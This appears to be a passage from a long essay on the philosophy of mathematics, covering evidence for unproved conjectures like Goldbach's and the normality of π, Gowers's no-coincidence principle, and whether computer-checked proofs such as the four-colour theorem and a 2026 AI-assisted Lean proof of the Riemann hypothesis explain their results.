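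One of Pólya's own conjectures shows that this kind of evidence can mislead. In 1919 he counted the prime factors of each number up to 1,500, including repetitions, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He found that at least half the numbers up to any point in that range have an odd number of prime factors, and conjectured that this is always so. The first exception after 1 is at 906,150,257. The conjecture was false even though it had passed the tests that Baker considers severe. This is consistent with Baker's view, which is only that such tests give some support.

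Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, gives another argument against some forms of Baker's earlier skepticism. If each new case adds at least a little support, and support can't exceed some maximum, then the total must approach a limit as one checks 0, 1, 2, and so on. Nearly all the support that checking can give therefore comes from an initial stretch of numbers. But the argument doesn't show how long this stretch is, or that the total support is large. It also assumes that every case adds something, which Baker denied in 2007.

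### A random model of the primes

Mathematicians have better evidence for Goldbach's conjecture than the lack of a known counterexample. Pólya noted that the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes tends to grow, though irregularly, from one for 6 to six for 60. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even numbers around 100,000 all have at least 500. Confidence in the conjecture rose sharply after Georg Cantor published a table of these counts up to 1,000 in 1894. For the conjecture to fail at a large number, the count would have to drop suddenly to zero.

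A random model of the primes predicts this growth. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N numbers near a large number N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, this is about one in 14. Whether a number is prime is not a matter of chance, but one can estimate how many pairs of primes add up to a million by pretending that it is:

- There are 500,000 ways to split a million into two positive whole numbers. If each number is prime with a chance of 1/13.8, independently of the other, both are prime in about 2,600 of them.
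- This ignores the fact that if one number is odd, so is the other. Only 250,000 of the pairs consist of odd numbers, but an odd number is twice as likely to be prime, so the estimate doubles to about 5,200.
- Similar corrections for division by 3, 5, 7 and so on, and for the fact that smaller numbers are prime more often, bring it to about 5,400.

The true count is 5,402.

The corrections also account for much of the irregularity. Subtracting a prime other than 3 from an even multiple of 3 never leaves a multiple of 3. Subtracting such a prime from any other even number leaves a multiple of 3 about half the time. Even multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many pairs as other even numbers of similar size. For example, 60 has six pairs, while 58 has four and 62 has three.

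Hardy and Littlewood proposed a formula of this kind, and wrote in 1922 that there is "no reasonable doubt that the theorem is correct". For each even number around 4 × 10¹⁸, where the checking stopped, the formula predicts more than a quadrillion pairs, and the prediction keeps growing for larger numbers. As Paseau puts it, if the counts didn't follow the model, some totally unknown phenomenon would have to be responsible, and there is no reason to expect one. The model also suggests that the smallest numbers are the most likely exceptions, so checking them is a serious test of this conjecture, whether or not Baker is right about small numbers in general.

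Mazur calls this "reasoning from randomness" and says it assumes that we know all the relevant constraints and can treat the rest as random. The first estimate above was wrong by a factor of two because it ignored the simple distinction between odd and even numbers. A subtler connection between primes could make the final estimate wrong too. So the argument is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion but further information could overturn it.

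Mathematicians have also proved statements close to the conjecture. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved that every odd number from 7 upward is the sum of three primes. Goldbach's conjecture implies this, since subtracting 3 leaves an even number that is the sum of two primes. But the result could easily be true even if Goldbach's conjecture had a few exceptions, so by the formula for verified consequences it adds only a little support for the conjecture. Mathematicians have also proved that exceptions, if any exist, become vanishingly rare among larger and larger numbers.

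### Believing without knowing why

This evidence can justify near-certainty that Goldbach's conjecture is true, but it gives no reason why each even number must be a sum of two primes. Checked cases are like the steps of a brute-force proof, except that they never cover every number. The random model comes closer to giving a reason, since it shows there are far more primes than the conjecture seems to need. But it works with average frequencies, and would make the same prediction for an even number that was an exception.

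The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that mathematicians distrust probabilistic methods partly because these methods don't explain their results. For example, one test for whether a number N is prime uses randomly chosen smaller numbers. If N is not prime, about half of the smaller numbers would reveal this. If 50 randomly chosen numbers reveal nothing, the chance that N is not prime but has escaped detection is about one in a quadrillion. A person can rely on this result without learning anything about why N has no factors.

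Paseau suggests that mathematicians could infer Goldbach's conjecture because its truth best explains the evidence. If so, the inference resembles Aristotle's argument that the planets are near because they don't twinkle. It goes from the evidence to what would explain it, and leaves the conjecture itself unexplained. Baker suggests that the conjecture may be a mathematical accident, in which case it would have no explanation, but the evidence for believing it would be just as good.

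## Gowers on reasons for mathematical truths

*What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers 2023) gives reasons a much larger role in mathematicians' beliefs about unproved statements. Gowers agrees with Pólya about how evidence should change mathematicians' confidence. But Bayes's rule only turns earlier probabilities into later ones, and Gowers wants to know what the earlier ones mean, since nobody can repeat Goldbach's conjecture like a coin toss and count how often it is true.

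He starts with an easier case. About 7 percent of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime. Gowers took five consecutive digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, which were 06441, and added them to 1,000,000. Before testing the result, he gave it a 7 percent chance of being prime, although its digits could not have been different. This made sense because he had no reason to think that his way of choosing favored primes or avoided them, so he could treat the number as typical of many others. (It turned out to be prime.)

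Gowers proposes that when mathematicians call a statement like Goldbach's conjecture "probably true", they are judging whether there is likely to be a reason for an exception, meaning an argument, rigorous or not, that would account for it. They base this judgment on their experience of how often such arguments have turned up in similar cases.

### Coincidences and miracles

Gowers links reasons to truth through the no-coincidence principle, that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. So if a statement could be false only through such a coincidence, and there is no reason for the coincidence, the statement is true.

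Some surprising possibilities have no natural probability. Anyone can multiply 3,571 by 7,919 in a few minutes, but recovering these two primes from 28,278,749 takes far longer. If P = NP, which means roughly that computers can quickly find any answer they can quickly check, then there is a fast way to undo multiplication simply because multiplication is fast. Gowers thinks anything so outrageous would need an explanation, though he wouldn't call it a coincidence. He therefore adds the no-miracle principle, that any apparent miracle in mathematics has a reason.

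Gowers also suggests that explanations of greater coincidences tend to be easier to find. He credits a similar idea to the number theorist Don Zagier, who argued that many problems are hard because solving them means proving that things happen just as one would expect. If an even number were not a sum of two primes, that would need an explanation, but it isn't clear that one is needed when an even number is such a sum. Gowers's principles can therefore support a statement even if there is no reason why it is true.

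### Why π is probably normal

A number is normal in base ten if every block of digits appears, in the long run, as often as it would among random digits. Each digit makes up a tenth of the expansion, each pair such as 47 makes up a hundredth of all pairs, and so on for longer blocks. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal, but as *Can π generate itself?* (2026) notes, nobody has proved it. Gowers points out that nobody can even rule out that all the digits beyond some point are 0s and 1s.

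His argument that π is normal has two steps:

- If π is not normal, there is a reason for the bias in its digits.
- Almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows clearly within the first million digits.

No bias had appeared in the 62.8 trillion digits of pi known when Gowers wrote, and 314 trillion are known now. Among that many random digits, the share of 7s would typically differ from 10 percent by about 0.000002 percentage points, so a simple count would reveal a bias that raised the share to 10.00001 percent.

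The first step applies the no-coincidence principle, and Gowers admits he can't rigorously rule out that π "just happens" to contain only finitely many 7s. The second step is weaker because it relies on what mathematicians can imagine, and he tests it with a number that would have misled them.

### A number that is almost whole

The number is

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925...

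The number isn't whole, but someone who calculated it to twelve decimal places would see only 9s after the decimal point. They might well conclude that it is whole, since it is hard to imagine a reason for a pattern that lasts twelve places and then stops.

Luck is a poor explanation for the 9s. If the fractional parts of such numbers were random, the chance of finding one this close to a whole number among e^(π√n) for n up to 1,000 would be about one in 700 million. The actual reason involves the j-function, whose coefficients match the dimensions of the Monster. The number 163 is the last on a short list of numbers k for which a number system built from √–k has unique factorization. It follows that the j-function takes a whole-number value, –640,320³, at q = –e^(–π√163). Putting this value of q into the series for j and rearranging gives

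e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 – 196,884/e^(π√163) + ....

The first two terms are whole numbers, the third is less than 10⁻¹², and the rest are far smaller. This explains both why the 9s appear and why they stop. The same explanation applies to 67, another number on the list, since e^(π√67) is 147,197,952,743.9999987 to seven places.

Gowers thinks this example doesn't weaken his argument about π. The 9s form a pattern that lasts a long time and then ends. If π is not normal, its digits contain a pattern that starts only after trillions of places, and he finds it very hard to imagine a proof that a bias starts so late.

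Whether a pattern ends late or starts late can depend on how it is described. If Goldbach's conjecture failed for some enormous number n, the failure could be described as the end of a long run of successes. But the random model of the primes predicts a vast number of pairs of primes that sum to n, so the failure could also be described as the start of a new pattern, which Gowers calls a "conspiracy", in which n – p is composite for every prime p below n. He allows that mathematicians who knew only that the conjecture had passed its checks would have to take possible failure seriously, because some patterns end late. The tables that count the pairs make failure much harder to explain, because they show no sign of a conspiracy even beginning.

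### Natural statements

The six digits of π that start at the 20th decimal place are 626433. The chance of getting these digits at random is one in a million, the same as the chance of 000000, but only 000000 would have been surprising. Gowers therefore counts an event as a miracle only if it is very improbable and has a simple, natural description. Six 9s in a row occur within the first thousand digits, which he finds surprising, but not enough to demand an explanation. Among a thousand random digits, the chance of six identical digits in a row is about 1 in 100.

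The need for a natural description resembles a problem the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised about generalizing from experience. A thing is "grue" if it is green until, say, the start of 2050 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue.

Gowers constructs an altered version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000. All the checks of Goldbach's conjecture agree with this version too. But it would take a miracle for Goldbach's conjecture to be false, and the evidence shows no sign of one. The altered version would be false if the primes just kept behaving as usual, so the same evidence gives no reason to believe it.

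This answer relies on the notion of a miracle, so Gowers also has to say which descriptions are natural. He proposes that a description is more natural the less "rigid" it is, meaning the less it depends on arbitrary constants. He compares two statements about groups:

- If combining any member with itself gives the neutral element, then the order in which one combines members never matters.
- If combining five copies of any member gives the neutral element, then the order never matters.

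The first statement is true and the second is false, but Gowers also thinks the first is more natural. Its condition means that every member is its own inverse, so the number 2 isn't really a constant, whereas the number 5 has no such special role. If the second statement had been true, he would have expected it to be a case of a more general fact about primes.

This criterion helps with Press's computer-generated formula for π. The formula is closer to π than e^(π√163) is to a whole number, but it needs arbitrary constants such as 889, so the match isn't a miracle. However, 163 looks just as arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the number theory behind it.

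Gowers accepts that what seems natural depends on what people know. When lines joining points on a circle divide it into regions, the first five counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so doubling is the natural guess. But a simple argument shows that n points can't produce more than n⁴ regions, and repeated doubling exceeds that from n = 18 onward. For someone who knows this, the natural guess is the simplest polynomial that fits the five numbers, which correctly predicts 31 regions for six points.

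Goodman's riddle also applies to the criterion, because the constants that a statement needs depend on the available vocabulary. People who had a basic word for "grue", and another for things that are blue until 2050 and green afterwards, would have to mention the date to define "green". Similarly, a mathematician could introduce a single symbol for 2^1,000,000,000. It seems right to reply that mathematicians keep the notions that prove useful and would soon drop this symbol, but this reply makes naturalness depend partly on the history of mathematics, and it doesn't resolve Baker's doubts about natural notions.

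### A reason before a proof

For Gowers, a reason doesn't have to be a rigorous proof, and a pattern that Chebyshev noticed among the primes shows how the two can differ. In 1853 he observed that primes leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 seem to be more common than primes leaving a remainder of 1. Up to 100,000, there are 4,808 with remainder 3 and 4,783 with remainder 1. In the long run, each kind makes up half of the primes. Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, recounts that Littlewood proved in 1914 that each kind overtakes the other infinitely often. Still, the primes with remainder 3 are ahead most of the time.

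The reason lies in the squares of primes. Number theorists study this race using Dirichlet L-functions, in which each prime counts as one, its square as half a prime, its cube as a third, and so on. This combined count tends to balance. Every odd prime has a square with remainder 1 (such as 9, 25 and 49), so the squares all add to the same side, and that side must have fewer primes for the totals to balance. Up to 100,000 there are 64 such squares, which suggests a lead of about 32 for the primes with remainder 3, compared with an actual lead of 25.

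This is not yet a proof, because each zero of the L-function adds an oscillation to the race, and the oscillations might overwhelm the effect of the squares. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak derived the bias from two assumptions:

- **The generalized Riemann hypothesis.** All the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. No single oscillation then grows faster than the effect of the squares.
- **Linear independence.** The imaginary parts of the zeros are not related by any equation with whole-number coefficients. The oscillations then behave like independent random quantities and rarely line up.

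They concluded that primes with remainder 3 lead about 99.59 percent of the time, on a scale that gives the stretch from x to 10x the same weight for every x. *Euler Products at the Centre and Applications to Chebyshev's Bias* (2024) calls this "a satisfactory explanation", although both assumptions were unproved at the time.

The first assumption is now a theorem. Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026, and in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking it by computer. The second remains an assumption. In *The centre of mass of the primes and a reflection of Chebyshev's bias*, Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi (2026) still list it among the conditions for results of this kind.

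Some results about weighted versions of the race no longer need any assumption. Hayani had shown that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds and each prime p counts as 1/√p, the primes with remainder 3 lead for all x outside a set whose share of the numbers shrinks to zero. Chebyshev had weighted each prime by e^(–pt) and claimed that the lead of the primes with remainder 3 grows without limit as t shrinks to zero. Neroli (2026), in *On the Fujii conjectures*, notes that this claim is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for a single L-function, so it is now a theorem too.

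So number theorists could identify the squares as the reason for the bias before anyone could prove that nothing outweighs them. This supports Gowers's decision to count some unproved arguments as reasons. But such an argument can leave it unclear how far a pattern extends. In 1988 Akio Fujii conjectured that Chebyshev's claim would still hold with the weight e^(–(px)^α), for any positive α. Larger values of α cut off the large primes more sharply. The conjecture was natural by Gowers's criterion, because it did not single out any value of α. Neroli proved that the weighted claim is true for α up to a critical value, which a computer calculation places near 20.404, and fails beyond it because the oscillations outweigh the squares.

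### Truths that may have no reason

Leibniz held that nothing is true without a reason, a view known as the principle of sufficient reason. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin thinks that mathematics refutes it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of axioms can prove every true statement of arithmetic. Chaitin's example is a number he calls Omega, the probability that a randomly generated computer program eventually stops. Each of its binary digits is definitely 0 or 1, but any given system of axioms can prove the values of only finitely many. In his Scientific American article *The Limits of Reason* (2006), Chaitin argues that Omega ends hopes for a mathematics "in which every true fact is true for a reason".

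Chaitin's argument equates reasons with proofs. *Incompressibility and Incompleteness*, a set of lecture notes, quotes him as saying that in pure mathematics "the reason that something is true is called a proof". The abstract of his lecture *Leibniz, Complexity and Incompleteness* (2008) gives a more careful version, in which the digits are "true for no reason simpler than themselves".

The philosopher Panu Raatikainen thinks this still doesn't make them true for no reason. In *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, he objects that many simple and beautiful theorems also follow only from axioms more complex than they are, and that it would be preposterous to call them true for no reason. Koskensilta (2006), in a message of the same title, reports a more basic complaint by the logician Torkel Franzén, that it is unclear what "true for a reason" means in mathematics.

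Gowers's principles still hold even if Chaitin is right about Omega. It is not an outrageous coincidence that a particular digit of Omega is 1 rather than 0. The digits don't form a suspicious pattern either, since mathematicians have proved that Omega is normal, which they have not yet done for π.

John Conway found possible examples that are much easier to understand. Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, considers a rule that turns an even number n into 3n/2, and an odd number n into the whole number nearest to 3n/4. Starting from 8 gives

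8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, ....

Conway called it "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious", that this sequence never returns to 8. An even step followed by an odd step multiplies a number by about 3/2 × 3/4, or 9/8, so the numbers should tend to grow. Conway followed the sequence from 8, forwards and backwards, until the numbers passed 10⁴⁰⁰. But he didn't expect anyone to prove the claim "in the absence of any reason why it should be" true.

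The physicist Freeman Dyson gave a similar example on the website Edge. He believed that writing a power of 2 backwards never produces a power of 5, and that nobody can prove it, because the digits of large powers of 2 seem to be random.

Conway proved that some problems of this general type can't be settled from any given axioms, but he didn't prove this for his question about 8. There he argues that the random model leaves a tiny chance of a return to 8, which is weak evidence that no proof exists. The random model of the primes also leaves a tiny chance of exceptions to Helfgott's theorem about sums of three primes, yet Helfgott proved the theorem. Conway's model also isn't fully reliable. Over 227 steps, the sequence that starts from 82 fell by a factor of more than 75,000, when he expected it to grow about 500,000-fold. He admitted that this casts some doubt on his probabilistic arguments.

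If he is nevertheless right, then 8 never returns, and there is no reason why. This still doesn't contradict Gowers, because mathematicians expect 8 not to return, and a return would be the outrageous coincidence. Gowers's principles are therefore much weaker than Leibniz's, since they require reasons only for truths that depart from what one would expect.

### What could justify Gowers's principles

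Zeilberger says the belief that every coincidence has a reason is unproved and unprovable, and compares it to a rabbi's taking God's existence as an axiom. Gowers doesn't claim to justify his principles either. He finds it "rather mysterious" that mathematics contains so many patterns and that they so often have explanations.

The most obvious support comes from experience, since monstrous moonshine and the closeness of e^(π√163) to an integer both turned out to have explanations. Gowers also mentions Neil Sloane's database of number sequences, where mathematicians often find that a sequence from their problem matches one from a different subject. The two sequences often turn out to be the same, and the mathematicians then look for the reason. But this record may be biased, because people treat a coincidence without an explanation as an open problem rather than a counterexample. Davis's claim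 that coincidences imply a covering theory had the same weakness.

A probabilistic argument also supports the no-coincidence principle. Suppose mathematicians have examined a billion natural statements, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true by pure luck. The expected number of such coincidences is 0.001, so if mathematicians do find a pattern this unlikely, it very probably has a reason. On this argument, the principle is probabilistic and could have exceptions. The argument also assumes that mathematical facts behave like random draws where there is no reason for a pattern, which is close to what the principle was supposed to establish.

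A proof would need exact definitions of "coincidence" and "reason". The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a precise version as a conjecture about one class of statements, which concern computer circuits. Even if someone proved the conjecture, the digits of π would need a separate argument.

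## Computer proofs that show no reason

Number theorists could explain Chebyshev's bias long before anyone could prove it. Conversely, computers have checked every step in the proofs of two famous theorems, yet many mathematicians say they still don't know why either is true.

### The four-color theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie guessed that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976, using more than a thousand hours of computer time.

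Their proof supposes that some map needs five colors and takes such a map with as few countries as possible, so four colors are enough for any smaller map. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces, implies that every map contains a country with at most five neighbors. If a country has three neighbors, one can shrink it to a point, color the rest of the map with four colors, and put the country back. Its neighbors use at most three colors, which leaves one for it.

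A country with four neighbors takes more work. Suppose the neighbors are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around the country. If a chain of red and blue countries links the red neighbor to the blue one, it separates the green neighbor from the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow in all the countries linked to the green neighbor by a chain of those two colors then turns that neighbor yellow and frees green for the middle country. If there is no such red and blue chain, swapping red and blue in the countries linked to the red neighbor by those colors frees red.

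Alfred Kempe invented this argument in 1879 and thought it also worked for five neighbors. In 1890 Percy Heawood found that the swaps can then interfere with each other, although the method still proves that five colors are enough. To prove that four are enough, Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbors by a list of about 1,500 larger arrangements of countries. They showed that any smallest counterexample must contain an arrangement from the list. The computer then checked, for each arrangement, that any map containing it can be colored if some smaller map can, so no smallest counterexample could contain it.

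In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a version of the four colour theorem's proof that used 633 arrangements and still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that covers both the written argument and the calculations.

Critics of the 1976 proof have made three complaints that are easy to confuse:

- It needs a machine, so readers must trust a calculation they can't do themselves.
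- Nobody can survey it, that is, read it through and keep the whole argument in view.
- It gives no reason why four colors are enough.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the computer proof of the four color theorem were relying on something like an experiment, because nobody could survey the proof. But a proof that is easy to survey may still give no reason. Anyone can divide the sixteen calculator numbers by 37 by hand, and the divisions don't show why 37 divides them all. Some proofs are impossible to survey even though they don't need a computer. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills hundreds of journal articles, and probably nobody has read them all.

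Gonthier's work largely removes the worry about trusting the machine, because a small, well-tested program now checks everything. Neither his work nor the shorter list supplies the missing reason, since 633 checks are hardly more illuminating than 1,500. The proof does offer some insight, because Heawood's argument gives a good idea of why five colors are enough, and Appel and Haken built on the same ideas. But it doesn't explain to readers why all the checks succeed.

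### The Riemann hypothesis

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of them. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s above 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ....

Euler found that the zeta function, the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive integers n, equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 – 1/pˢ), for each prime p, so the function contains information about the primes. Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex values of s in 1859. It is zero at –2, –4, –6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2 (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

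This means that the number of primes up to x stays close to a standard estimate. When x is at least 2,657, the error is less than (√x × ln x)/(8π). When x is a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, the bound on the error is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is about 38,000.

Many mathematicians, including Gowers in 2023, were confident that the hypothesis was true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes his remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper.

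Eight days earlier, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had listed four things to check about any proof released in this form. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the next day that Alpöge's proof passed on all four:

- **The statement.** The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
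- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement and not something similar.
- **The logic.** Several independently written programs accepted the proof, so it doesn't rely on a bug in Lean. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and few long proofs have been checked so thoroughly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent programs checked it in less than half an hour. But Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

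### Attempts at a readable version

Alpöge also had a version in ordinary language, which he called a "massive unreadable travesty" and decided not to release. He said it was more than 250,000 pages long, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) repeated the figure. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take more than eight years.

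Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, rewrote the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines.

Explanations in prose are less complete. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. Roughly, a zero to the right of the critical line would make such sums too large. The guide reduces this bound to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one estimate unproved.

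The number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof in Cambridge on December 1, and hundreds of mathematicians came, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, which attempts a proof separate from the Lean one. Readers using AI models reported problems in the manuscript within hours, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo considers it far from ready.

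Specialists have an outline of the Lean proof. It adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for the counterpart of the hypothesis, already proved by Weil, that limits how many solutions certain equations have in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros, counting repetitions, than its degree, so the degree limits the number of solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The new proof imitates one with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, which has about √x links for a sum over primes up to x. The outline suggests where a reason might lie, although a reader can't yet follow the argument from beginning to end.

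### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say mathematicians should want a proof to be shareable and give people insight. They think a formal proof that nobody understands falls short of this ideal. For most of history, they point out, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and mathematicians could then share those ideas. An intelligible proof also gives its readers a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, since in principle they can check it on their own.

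Accepting the proof doesn't require taking Alpöge's word for it, because people who doubt it can run the checkers themselves. They then rely on software, but mathematicians who accept the classification of finite simple groups rely on colleagues, who also make mistakes. If a proof had to be intelligible by definition, the Riemann hypothesis would now be certain but unproved, and would become proved when someone wrote a good enough exposition. It seems clearer to say that it has a proof but lacks an explanation.

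Many mathematicians say roughly that. On what philosophers call the Standard View, an ordinary proof justifies its theorem only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof. Jeremy Avigad defends a version of this view, on which an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal derivation. He also values understanding, but as a further aim. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct and looked forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas". Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks a Lean certificate is the strongest check available and that distilling the ideas will take years.

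In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) reject the Standard View as an account of what makes proofs valuable. They hold that correctness, meaning formalizability, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. Kempe's failed proof is a good example of a valuable but incorrect proof, since Heawood got his theorem from it, and Appel and Haken got one of their main tools.

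Weatherall and Wolfson also conclude that "the mere generation of correct proofs is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics". The Riemann hypothesis is a difficult case for this view. As Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The new proof made all of these results unconditional at once, before anyone had understood it. Weatherall and Wolfson could reply that the value lies in the older, intelligible proofs, but those proofs couldn't remove the assumption, however well people understood them.

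Weatherall and Wolfson discuss a 1999 thought experiment in which Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. The Lean proof is more useful than an oracle's "yes" because it contains an argument. Sernau could shorten that argument, and Rubinstein could find its main inequality.

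In June 2026 an interdisciplinary group of researchers issued the Leiden Declaration, a set of professional guidelines for using AI in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede report complaints that AI companies have not respected many of these guidelines, including those on open science and human authorship. Their point about the history of proof also suggests a worry that solving a hard problem is no longer good evidence of understanding it, as it was when nobody could solve one without understanding it.

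Fields medalist Terence Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs, until a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted by McBurnett). Similarly, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute will not pay its prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. Withholding the prize doesn't imply that the Riemann hypothesis is still open, since a prize can require more than a correct proof.

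### What the accounts of explanation imply

On the understanding view, the Lean proof doesn't yet explain the Riemann hypothesis, because it hasn't given readers enough understanding. Buzzard's remark fits this well. The view also implies that Sernau's longer edition may explain better than the compact one, although the two contain essentially the same argument.

On the dependence view, both editions should explain equally well, and the original might already have contained an explanation that nobody had read. Steiner's conditions suggest how to look for it. An explanatory proof should adapt to related cases, and this one also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. An explanatory proof should also fail where the theorem is false. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function whose zeros have the same mirror symmetry about the critical line as those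 of the zeta function, but some of its zeros lie off the line. Unlike the zeta function, it has no product over primes. Readers who find the step of the Lean proof that fails for this function will learn something about what the hypothesis depends on.

The mirror symmetry also matters to the salience view. It explains why any zeros off the line must come in pairs, one on each side, but not why there are none. People find the hypothesis striking because it puts infinitely many zeros on one line. A proof that rules out every exception by the same inequality treats them all alike, which Lange should count in its favor. It is too early to say whether that inequality comes from a similar feature of the zeta function. The four-color theorem is also striking for its unity, since it covers every possible map, but its proof goes through hundreds of separate checks. Lange can therefore agree with most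 mathematicians that the proof doesn't explain the theorem.

The four-color proof is a harder case for Kitcher's unification view. The computer runs the same procedure on every arrangement, which looks like a single pattern with many conclusions. Unless Kitcher can exclude that pattern, the checks may belong to the explanatory store, as Tarski's procedure seemed to. The Riemann proof may also count as explanatory on his view, since it yields results about infinitely many L-functions from one method. Neither result depends on whether anyone can follow the derivations.

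### Whether there is a reason to find

Not having found a readable reason is weak evidence that none exists, especially so soon after the proof. Suppose someone thinks it 90 percent likely that the Riemann hypothesis has a reason people can grasp, and thinks that such a reason, if it exists, had a 5 percent chance of being found within two weeks. If two weeks pass without anyone finding it, Bayes's rule lowers the 90 percent only to about 89.5. These figures are invented, but the speed at which the proof shrank supports optimism. Its original length mostly reflected how Alpöge and Claude produced it, and Alpöge has said he expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

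Gowers's principles don't clearly settle whether the Riemann hypothesis, if true, must be true for a reason. Infinitely many zeros on a single line look like a miracle, and a miracle would need a reason. But the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about the numbers of prime factors that Pólya counted. Give each whole number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repetitions, and –1 if it has an odd number. The hypothesis holds exactly when, for every power c above 1/2, the running total up to x eventually stays between –x^c and x^c. Totals of random +1s and –1s behave in the same way. In this form, the hypothesis is only that the primes behave as one would expect of chance, so a reason would be needed if it were false.

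The four-color theorem has gone without a short proof for fifty years, which is stronger evidence that no graspable reason for it exists. Suppose someone began with even odds that there was such a reason, and thought that if there was, it had a 60 percent chance of being found in that time. They would now put the probability that it exists at about 29 percent. Baker's suggestion that the theorem may be a mathematical accident is therefore reasonable.

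There is also a hint in the other direction. Heawood showed that on a surface with g holes, such as a doughnut, which has one, the number of colors that is always enough is

(7 + √(1 + 48g))/2,

rounded down to a whole number. For the doughnut this gives 7. Heawood's proof works only for surfaces with at least one hole, but for g = 0, which covers flat maps, the formula gives 4. One agreement between small numbers may be luck. But later work showed that on surfaces with holes, too, no smaller number of colors is always enough, so the formula is exact in every case. If this is not a coincidence, some argument should cover flat maps and doughnuts together, and nobody has found one.

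## Proofs and explanations of neural network behavior

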